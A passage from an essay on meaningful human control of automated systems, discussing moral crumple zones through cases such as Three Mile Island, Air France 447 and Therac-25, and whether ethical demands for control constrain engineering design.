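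This is a strong argument against requiring real-time control everywhere, but it is weaker as an account of what control is. Wood writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it recklessly. Elsewhere, though, he requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and the person firing blindly cannot foresee where the bullets will land. Unless he keeps to that requirement, almost any weapon someone chose to launch would count as under meaningful human control. He also assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field.

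### The nearest person gets the blame

A vague demand for control can also do ethical harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a control room that others had designed.

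Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots.

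Elish argues that certification contributes to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, if it hands over a confusing situation and the pilot can't handle it, only the pilot has failed. The US rule that makes the pilot in command responsible also applies no matter how much of the flying the software does. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the operator.

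Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses from their screens, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish suggests that crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

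Experimental results are also mixed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments asking about 1,800 people to imagine a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human member. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

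Elish's argument does not require the operator to get the blame every time. A company that keeps a person in the loop so that someone will be responsible may only have found someone to blame. The concept can cause this problem, but a more careful version can help prevent it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, for example, would limit people's responsibility to what they have the authority and ability to control.

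### Can ethics leave the design alone?

That rule is both ethical and useful to an engineer. It rules out a car whose manufacturer makes the driver responsible for emergencies that leave no time to react. *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment, also draws design advice from an ethical concern. It warns that software that restricts overseers' choices can undermine the responsibility oversight was meant to secure, and it recommends designs that give overseers the knowledge and influence that responsibility requires.

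If the general concept of human control rules out some designs, it already guides engineers, even if it does not specify what to build instead. Anyone who wants to keep the concept out of engineering would therefore have to hold that it rules out no designs, and then it is hard to see what ethical purpose it serves.

Defenders of the separation can reply that ethics may change something other than a system's design. A health ministry could compensate every patient harmed by an insulin pump without changing the pump. A hospital could refuse to give the pump to patients who cannot hear its alarm. If two clinics prescribed identical pumps, but one explained the risks and the other hid them, only the second would have wronged its patients. Defenders can add that ruling out a bad design falls far short of specifying a good one.

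The best objection is that these decisions often involve the design. The ministry could not easily tell which patients the pump had harmed unless the pump recorded its doses, and the hospital might ask the manufacturer for a vibrating alarm. People who discuss control without engineers may also ask for something impossible, such as a driver who can take over instantly after an hour of watching the road.

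The defenders are right that a concept can be ethically useful without excluding any design, but they cannot assume that it will never exclude one. The reply about the recipe also concedes that ethical demands set limits for engineers. Anyone who appeals to human control should therefore be able to name a design, a use or a way of assigning blame that it excludes. A pump manufacturer could say that it will not sell a pump whose alarm depends on a phone, or that it will not blame a sleeping patient for missing an alarm. If it cannot name any such exclusion, its promise of human control probably serves only Davidovic's fifth purpose.
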